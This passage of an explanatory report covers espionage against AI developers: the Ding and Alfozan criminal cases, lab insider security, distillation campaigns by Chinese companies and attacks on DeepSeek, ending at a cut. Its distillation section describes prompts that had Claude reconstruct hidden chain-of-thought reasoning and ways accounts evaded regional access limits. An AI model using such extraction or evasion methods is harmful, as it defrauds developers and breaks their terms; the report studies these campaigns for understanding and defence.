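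Part of the reason is that a university department or research group may run its own server, and the central security team may not know which version of a program is on it. A company can usually require every team to update. Universities also have to give access to students, visitors and outside collaborators, many of whom use their own laptops. The security company GajShield points out that this openness makes it harder to control access and monitor what people do. A login from an unfamiliar place might alarm a company's security staff but could be ordinary at a university with researchers abroad.

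UNC6508 stayed inside a university for more than two years, whereas OpenAI says its filters stopped the May 2024 phishing emails before they reached corporate inboxes. Company laboratories are not always well protected, however, as the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum showed.

Universities have less AI technology worth stealing than the leading AI companies do. Few can afford the computing power to train a leading model, so their servers are unlikely to hold model weights comparable to OpenAI's or Google's. Academics also publish most of their results and often release their code, while the leading companies keep their best training methods secret. The main exception would be professors who also advise or work for AI companies, since they may discuss confidential work in their university email. No public report describes hackers singling out such people.

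### Reading AI research before publication

A state that reads a university's unpublished AI research could learn results months before they appear in a journal or at a conference, though researchers often shorten that lead by posting drafts online. The estimates cited earlier imply that half a year of algorithmic progress across the whole field reduces the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. One university's email would contain only a tiny part of that progress, and the state would still have to work out which unpublished results will hold up. For most academic AI research, waiting for publication takes fewer resources than an intrusion.

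Email is more valuable for what researchers never publish. Like OpenAI's forum, it may reveal failed experiments and private doubts. It may also contain grant proposals and confidential peer reviews.

Work for the armed forces is probably the most valuable target. Researchers may be free to publish a general method for recognising objects in images, but not the fact that a drone programme uses it or the conditions in which it fails. A foreign military could use those details to build countermeasures, and could not get them by waiting for publication. This fits UNC6508's list, which includes AI alongside uncrewed vehicles, military commands and defence companies.

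Email also contains information about the researchers themselves. A grant application can show who leads a project and who is short of money, and a reference letter can show who is about to move to a company. GajShield says university mailboxes may also contain travel plans. An intelligence service that knows which conference a researcher will attend can send somebody to meet them there.

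## Employees and job applicants suspected of spying on AI companies

In two American criminal cases, prosecutors have accused engineers of misusing the access they had as employees of AI companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to hiding a recorder in one of the company's conference rooms. Nobody has shown that a government directed or supported either man.

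### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he started copying internal documents in the spring of 2022. He copied information from them into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government said he transferred 1,255 documents, roughly 14,000 pages, within about a year.

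This method probably helped him avoid notice, because a security tool that scans for company documents leaving the network may not recognise a PDF made from notes. The files were also far smaller than a set of model weights, and 14,000 pages would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The documents included chip blueprints and described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Google designs its own AI chips partly so that it can buy fewer from Nvidia, the leading supplier. American export controls limit the supply of Nvidia's best chips in China, so a company there would have an even stronger reason to want such designs, though it would still need a factory able to make the chips.

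When the government first charged Ding in March 2024, it alleged that he had secretly worked for two China-based companies (Justice Department, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). Prosecutors said an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him when he began copying. Poritz (2026) reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* that Ding founded an AI supercomputing company in 2023 with the chief executive of a firm called RongShu.

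Ding then gave a public talk at a technology conference in China and told potential investors that he could reproduce Google's supercomputing platform. In December 2023, Google found out about the talk and his company. It cut off his network access and dismissed him at the end of the month. By then he had downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop. He had been copying documents for about a year before the talk exposed him. An intelligence agent would have had good reason to avoid speaking publicly, so Ding's behaviour looks more like that of an entrepreneur seeking money.

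At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. In their closing argument, they said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue (Poritz, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The lawyers also said that Ding had made personal notes to help him remember his work, and that people in Silicon Valley often prepare to start a company while still employed. The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody.

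The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence's argument about access failed, but if the figure of 160,000 is right, many other people could have copied the same documents.

### Theft and economic espionage

American law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or "instrumentality" of one, such as a company it controls. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for each count of theft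 and 15 for each count of economic espionage.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing in a 2025 ruling that the law doesn't require this, according to Courthouse News. Someone who steals a design without telling anyone, intending to use it to build something for a foreign ministry, can therefore be guilty of economic espionage. Even if Ding's espionage convictions had survived, they would not have shown that the Chinese government asked for Google's files or knew about them.

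Prosecutors added the espionage charges in February 2025. Chhabria allowed them to go to trial but, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, wrote in June 2025 that it seemed "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself".

After the verdict, the dispute was over whether Ding already meant to work with Chinese government instrumentalities when he stole the documents. Prosecutors had told the jury that he stole them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of that intent came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. A prosecutor replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022.

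Prosecutors also relied on Ding's download of the documents to his laptop in December 2023, which came after the evidence of his interest in working with the Chinese government. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had not argued to the jury that the download was another theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this with "a few sentences" at the trial.

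On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that in the last months of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

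The theft convictions stand, and the court scheduled sentencing for 1 September. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted after the August ruling that prosecutors could appeal against the acquittal but had not said whether they would. Prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China, as the same article says, but they didn't have to. They only had to prove that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, and they failed to do so.

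The acquittal depended partly on how prosecutors presented their case, so it doesn't rule out a state link. But after an 11-day trial there was still no sign that anyone in the Chinese government was involved. In January, the Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the files "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China", but the judge later overturned that part of the verdict. The case counts as "asserted by a government" on the scale of evidence for a state link, and a court has found the evidence insufficient.

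The case shows that an engineer thought Google's training infrastructure was worth stealing and later hoped to get money from the Chinese government. A government that spends heavily on AI can attract stolen technology this way without asking for it.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and connected it to one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the government's announcement. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosts discussions of unpublished research,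 product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments.

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026), he pleaded not guilty in November and his trial is due to start in January 2027.

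The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. But according to the complaint, cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use the room. Prosecutors say he had asked a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and about "leadership and exec" locations.

They also say he used his wife's account with a chatbot to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. Some of the questions were about the specific device, including its MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of hardware. The government did not mention any charges against his wife in its announcement.

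On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. The complaint alleges only that he seemed to be looking for a device, although KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions an image from that day as showing him planting one. His lawyers asked the public to withhold judgement.

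The Associated Press reported that OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. The statement doesn't mention conversations, which a recorder in a conference room would capture and which can reveal algorithmic secrets.

If the recorder only saved sound to a memory card, whoever planted it would have had to come back for the card to hear the recordings, and OpenAI found the device first. The chatbot requests also mentioned "live listening" through a web browser, which would have let someone hear the conversations as they happened, but it's unclear whether the device could do this.

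In November, prosecutors also claimed that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. These claims may be consistent with OpenAI's statement, since confidential files don't necessarily contain source code or customer data. But OpenAI made the statement only days after the arrest, when the FBI was still investigating.

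### Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials

Prosecutors have described many contacts between Alfozan and people close to the Saudi state, mainly to argue that he might flee the country before trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the royal family who wanted him to return home for a job on an AI initiative. In May 2026, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

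Prosecutors also say he planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October, on a one-way ticket, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. A Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to prosecutors cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and, on 19 October, ordered him held until trial.

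This is relevant to whether Alfozan would stay for his trial, but it is weak evidence that a government was behind the recorder. A government can want an experienced engineer for a national AI project without wanting him to bug his employer, and recruiting him is legal. Consulates commonly help citizens who are arrested abroad. Bhutia, in *Espionage Comes For AI*, adds that Alfozan studied on a scholarship and that a Riyadh investment firm with a Saudi prince among its partners listed him as a venture partner, but says that none of these associations proves he was acting for a government. A Saudi engineer who does business in Saudi Arabia could easily have such contacts.

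The complaint does not explain what he meant to do with any recordings. The job offer might suggest a motive, since inside knowledge of OpenAI could be useful in a new job, but he could have wanted that knowledge for his own career, as Ding did, or for another reason.

American law also makes it a crime to act in the country as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Justice Department. In 2019, the same prosecutors' office that is pursuing Alfozan accused two former Twitter employees of doing this, alleging that they had given Saudi officials private information about Twitter users (Justice Department, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). Its complaint against Alfozan contains no such allegation.

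In November, Alfozan's lawyer asked the court to release him. The lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the request assumed without support that their investigation was complete.

On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. According to KQED, they argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with officials, gave him an incentive to leave. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

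Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October that the case showed why winning the global AI race was a matter of national security. Bhutia wrote that it may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI company. That is premature because no court has yet confirmed anything about the recorder. Ding's theft from Google also came earlier. A state link is at most "suspected", because no public evidence shows a government behind the recorder, and Alfozan's nationality is not evidence of one.

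### Applicants with false identities

Ding and Alfozan worked under their own names, but Anthropic told American regulators in the filing for its 2026 share listing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and that it expected this to continue. The company also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Constantin (2026) quotes the filing in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

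Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence that it will. But in its sentence about applicants, Anthropic also describes something that has already happened, and a company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors about its past. Some people very likely did apply to Anthropic under false identities.

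Who they were is much less certain. The quoted passage doesn't say how many there were, which jobs they wanted, whether Anthropic hired any of them or whether a government sent them. A person may hide their identity to get a salary they couldn't get under their own name, for example because they live in a sanctioned country. American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under other people's names, largely to earn money for their government. Such a worker would be linked to a state and might have no interest in AI research, but could still copy what they had access to or sell that access.

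Getting an applicant hired has some advantages over phishing for an intelligence service. The new employee gets a company laptop and accounts, and can ask colleagues questions that would look suspicious coming from an outsider. But research jobs at leading laboratories are hard to get, and the interviews test skills that are difficult to fake. An impostor would have a better chance in a support role or with a contractor, where the checks may be lighter.

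### Security inside the laboratories

According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times investigation, the laboratories are trying to protect themselves from their own staff and visitors. OpenAI has hired people from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separates private meeting rooms from public ones.

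Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own employees. The company told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and controls what they can access. Its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

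Restricted areas are the measure most relevant to the OpenAI recorder. If the complaint is right, an engineer who was not authorized to use the room entered it at least once, so a rule about who could go in was not enough without a lock. OpenAI found the device within about two days and says its AI models helped it understand the device, trace its origin and identify who planted it.

Vetting would probably have made less difference in either case. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he copied anything, and prosecutors say he began when another company was trying to recruit him. A background check in 2019 could not have found a plan he hadn't made yet. Vetting works better against false identities, because a company can check documents and speak to former employers. Meeting a new employee in person also makes it harder for one person to attend the interview and another to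 do the job.

Monitoring could have caught Ding earlier, because he uploaded documents to a personal account over roughly a year, and a company can block or flag such uploads from work computers. Similarly, OpenAI could have noticed unusual questions about executives' meeting rooms. But thousands of employees look up a room or a colleague's calendar for ordinary reasons, so flagging every such question would mostly catch innocent people. Employees may also resent having former intelligence officers read their activity logs.

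Limiting what each employee can read reduces the damage from spying without requiring the company to guess who is dishonest. If only a few hundred people had been able to open Google's documents, fewer people could have stolen them and a thief would have been easier to find. These limits slow research, because engineers solve problems partly by reading what other teams have tried. They also reduce what a hacker can get by breaking into one employee's account, so they would have helped against the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum as well.

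### Suspicion by nationality

People often react to cases like these by suspecting employees from particular countries. Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast in October that he was "90 percent" certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon may be right, but his estimate doesn't identify anyone, and a company that took it seriously might start by scrutinizing its Chinese staff more closely.

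US federal law prohibits most employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or treating them worse at work because of their national origin. The law makes exceptions for some jobs that require a security clearance, and export rules may require a company to get a licence before it shows certain technology to citizens of some countries. But neither the exceptions nor the export rules allow an AI company to treat every Saudi or Chinese employee as a suspect.

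In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage case against Ding if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360. The theft convictions rest on what Ding copied and where he put it, and the same records would have been equally strong evidence against an American.

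American laboratories also depend heavily on researchers from abroad, many of them from China, and suspicion can drive them away. A researcher who feels unwelcome can go home, or decide not to come, and work for a competitor. Someone who has spent years training models remembers much of how to do it, so a company that drives them out may lose more knowledge than a spy would have taken.

The best argument for considering nationality is that a government may be able to pressure its own citizens more easily, particularly if their families still live in the country. This risk is real and fits Anthropic's warning about pressure on staff. But nearly all of these people are innocent, and they would be the victims of any such pressure. Intelligence services also recruit people from other countries, for instance with money, and a company that looked mainly at passports would be more likely to miss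 them.

A company can do more about this risk by making it safe for employees to report an approach. A member of Moolenaar's committee staff reported one when a supposed consulting firm offered him money. An engineer who gets a similar message from an official in their home country is less likely to report it if they expect to lose their access or job.

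## Large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies

A company can copy some of an AI model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. It doesn't need to break into the developer's systems or recruit one of the developer's employees. American agencies and AI developers accuse several leading Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The evidence against the companies is fairly strong, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government directed them.

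### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a small academic example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then gave Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little more training on these examples. Such training changes the student's weights to make it more likely to answer as the teacher did.

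A model trained on another model's answers learns more when those answers include the reasoning behind them. Distillers therefore want the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers often hide or shorten. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

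The teacher can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for this grading. The teacher can also generate tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

The student gains skills in the areas the questions cover, but the distiller does not get the teacher's weights, source code or training methods, because it receives only the teacher's answers. AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student must also already be fairly capable to gain much from difficult examples.

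The main benefit of distillation is that it saves the distiller time and computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times. The Shanghai researchers warned, however, that too much distillation could stifle original innovation in the long term and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

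### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic published a count of exchanges, each a request and Claude's response. Lawfare reported Anthropic's first count for Alibaba in the summer, and a later one appeared in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story published by Internazionale.

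| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period or date of report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Reported February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million exchanges took place after 5 June, and the public accusation that month did not stop the traffic. But Anthropic may also have become better at recognising it.

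Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution of the three campaigns it described in February. Internet addresses and data attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

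Anthropic's evidence is better than what investigators have in most hacking cases, because the company keeps records of every request to its own service. But outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accused, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it already supported.

The counts may also include some ordinary use. Anthropic found that one network of resellers mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. American agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation. An engineer working with such a tool can generate hundreds of exchanges a day. Anthropic says it recognises distillation when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill.

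### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the distillation targeted skills including reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and customer service.

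Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and other American developers also restrict access by region. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around these restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, through services that offer many models, and through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". These routes made it harder to identify who was sending the requests. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

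The agencies also wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence of importance. Developers first train a leading model on trillions of tokens of text, so billions of distilled tokens would be a tiny share of the total. But they tend to use distilled answers in the later stages of training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference. Measuring how much the answers mattered would require comparing models trained with and without them.

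Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies listed models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence.

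The agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the number, but DeepSeek's technical report had already stated that the number covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's findings support for four of the six companies. But Anthropic shares technical information about these campaigns with the authorities, so it and the agencies may be relying on some of the same evidence.

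### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government's awareness was hardly in doubt by the time of the advisory, because Anthropic had made its accusations public in February and China's Commerce Ministry had answered American accusations against Moonshot in July. It would be more informative to know whether officials were aware of the campaigns in 2024 and 2025, and whether they helped.

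CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. This is a stronger claim than saying they know about it, though the documents Reuters reviewed give it some support. In those documents, the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. A company can follow that advice by shrinking its own models, as American developers routinely do, so the encouragement doesn't amount to approval of fraudulent accounts.

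Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) relays a report that the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models since 2023. Such a ban suggests that Beijing did not order the whole industry to distill rival models, although it could still have asked particular companies to do so.

DeepSeek's prompts show a trace of another kind of state influence. Anthropic found that some of them asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Chinese rules restrict what chatbots can tell the public, so a company would have reason to do this even if the state had not told it where to get its training data.

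The link to the state is more direct in research for the Chinese armed forces. A Reuters story on MyJoyOnline reports that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation to build small, specialised models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, compiled some of the papers behind the story. The papers show that Chinese military institutions value American models, but they are not evidence that the military was involved in the six companies' campaigns.

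On the scale of evidence for a state link, distillation by Chinese companies falls under "asserted by a government", but the assertion is only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Better Chinese models serve that government's aims, but they also serve the companies' own, and a competitor in any country would have the same commercial motive.

Press coverage doesn't always separate the companies from the state. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, "primarily" in China, of distillation campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) turned this into an accusation against the country. The article also describes the entities as "cracking into" American networks, although distillation works through a service the developer sells.

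### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI, according to AsiaOne. An American official said the Chinese officials were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce has been less conciliatory in its public statements. In late July, its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is reasonable for training a model from scratch but less persuasive for the later stages of training, particularly if a company can redirect its requests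 to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that, after the advisory, the ministry called distillation a "neutral technical means" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the Foreign Ministry had not addressed the allegations against each company or the account of how they routed their requests. Stan also knew of no response from the companies on these points.

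Moonshot had denied an earlier accusation in July, saying that its Kimi K3 model came from its own advances and not from distillation, according to AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*, an automated news summary. But the agencies wrote in September that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges.

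Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the companies' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They may want to protect the developers' reputation, but their account is consistent with the limits of distillation, which can't supply the engineers, chips or capable student model that a company needs before it starts.

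### Whether it is theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the dispute is about permission and deception. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July, Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation for making models smaller and more efficient but condemned covert, large-scale distillation that aims to steal proprietary technology.

OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit it without permission. A customer who violates these terms breaches a contract, which is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. Opening accounts under false identities may break other laws, regardless of how the customer uses the answers.

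It is harder to show that the answers themselves are stolen property. American copyright law does not protect text without a human author, and a developer would also struggle to call an answer a trade secret after sending it to a customer. The chain of thought may be different if the developer hides it and somebody uses deceptive prompts to extract it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, so they are of little help for now.

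Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called the complaints ironic because Anthropic trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. This weakens the developers' moral position, but it doesn't show that the Chinese companies were entitled to use fraudulent accounts.

The Chinese ministry's complaint about double standards is weaker. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the companies behind those models published them for others to use, while Anthropic tried to keep Chinese companies out.

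### Distillation and the need to break in

For a company that wants a better product within months, distillation has advantages over hacking. Distillation requires no malware or insider, and the likely penalty is a banned account. It therefore reduces the need to steal a model's weights, at least for companies that can train a good student model.

Distillation does much less to replace the other kinds of theft. A distiller can query only the models it can access, and developers often have stronger models they have not released. It also cannot learn from a chatbot which experiments failed or what the company plans to build next. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 could have learned this, and so could the group that emailed malware to OpenAI staff in 2024 if the attempt had worked.

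The scale of the campaigns is strong evidence that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models. The companies kept collecting the models' answers despite bans and, by the summer of 2026, the threat of American sanctions. The campaigns' scale is weaker evidence of what government hackers want, since they may prioritize other targets, such as the AI policy experts and military research described earlier. There is no public evidence that any of the six companies asked hackers to break into an American laboratory.

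Better defences against distillation could make stealing a model's weights more attractive. The agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation, so that the responses are less useful as training data, and Anthropic is working on similar measures. Someone who had stolen the weights could avoid these defences by running the model privately, with its chain of thought visible, and generating as many answers as their computers could produce.

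## Attacks on Chinese AI developers, and attackers from other countries

DeepSeek, one of the companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, was flooded with junk traffic in January 2025, around the time it released its R1 model. The attackers have not been publicly identified. In March 2026, hackers linked to North Korea got malicious code into the process OpenAI uses to certify its Mac apps, though they do not seem to have targeted OpenAI specifically.

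### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek reported problems on its status page on 27 January 2025. Within three hours it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and said it was temporarily limiting registrations, according to IsDown's copy of its notices in *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025). Existing users could still log in. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reported that the company did not answer questions about the source of the attacks.

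Most of the technical detail comes from XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company Qi An Xin. In the state-run Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), XLab says DeepSeek had faced distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks since 3 or 4 January. In these attacks, many machines send a service so much traffic that real users can't get through. The first suspected attacks came more than two weeks before DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the publicity around R1 can't explain them.

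From 20 January, the attackers mainly used a method called reflection. They sent small requests to poorly protected servers and forged DeepSeek's address as the sender, so the servers sent much larger replies to DeepSeek. This traffic is fairly easy to filter. On 27 and 28 January, the attackers switched to requests that imitated ordinary users, which are harder to block.

Two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attacks on DeepSeek on 30 January. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely by its operator, and these two carried out attacks for paying customers. XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands as in the wave two days earlier, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). The security company Antiy relied on XLab's finding in *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to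 Attacks on Deepseek* (2025), so its report is not independent confirmation. But another Chinese firm, 360, said it had also detected the botnets in its own monitoring.

A DDoS attack makes a service unavailable without copying anything from it. The only reported sign that anyone also tried to break in is the many attempts to guess passwords that XLab saw from 3 a.m. Beijing time on 28 January. XLab doesn't say whose accounts were targeted or whether any attempt worked. In *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, an article by 郭 and 马 based on interviews with Chinese security experts, Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, thought that intruders were bound to try to break into DeepSeek to learn about its technology, and that a DDoS attack could serve as cover. He said there was too little information to judge whether this had happened.

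### What an American address shows

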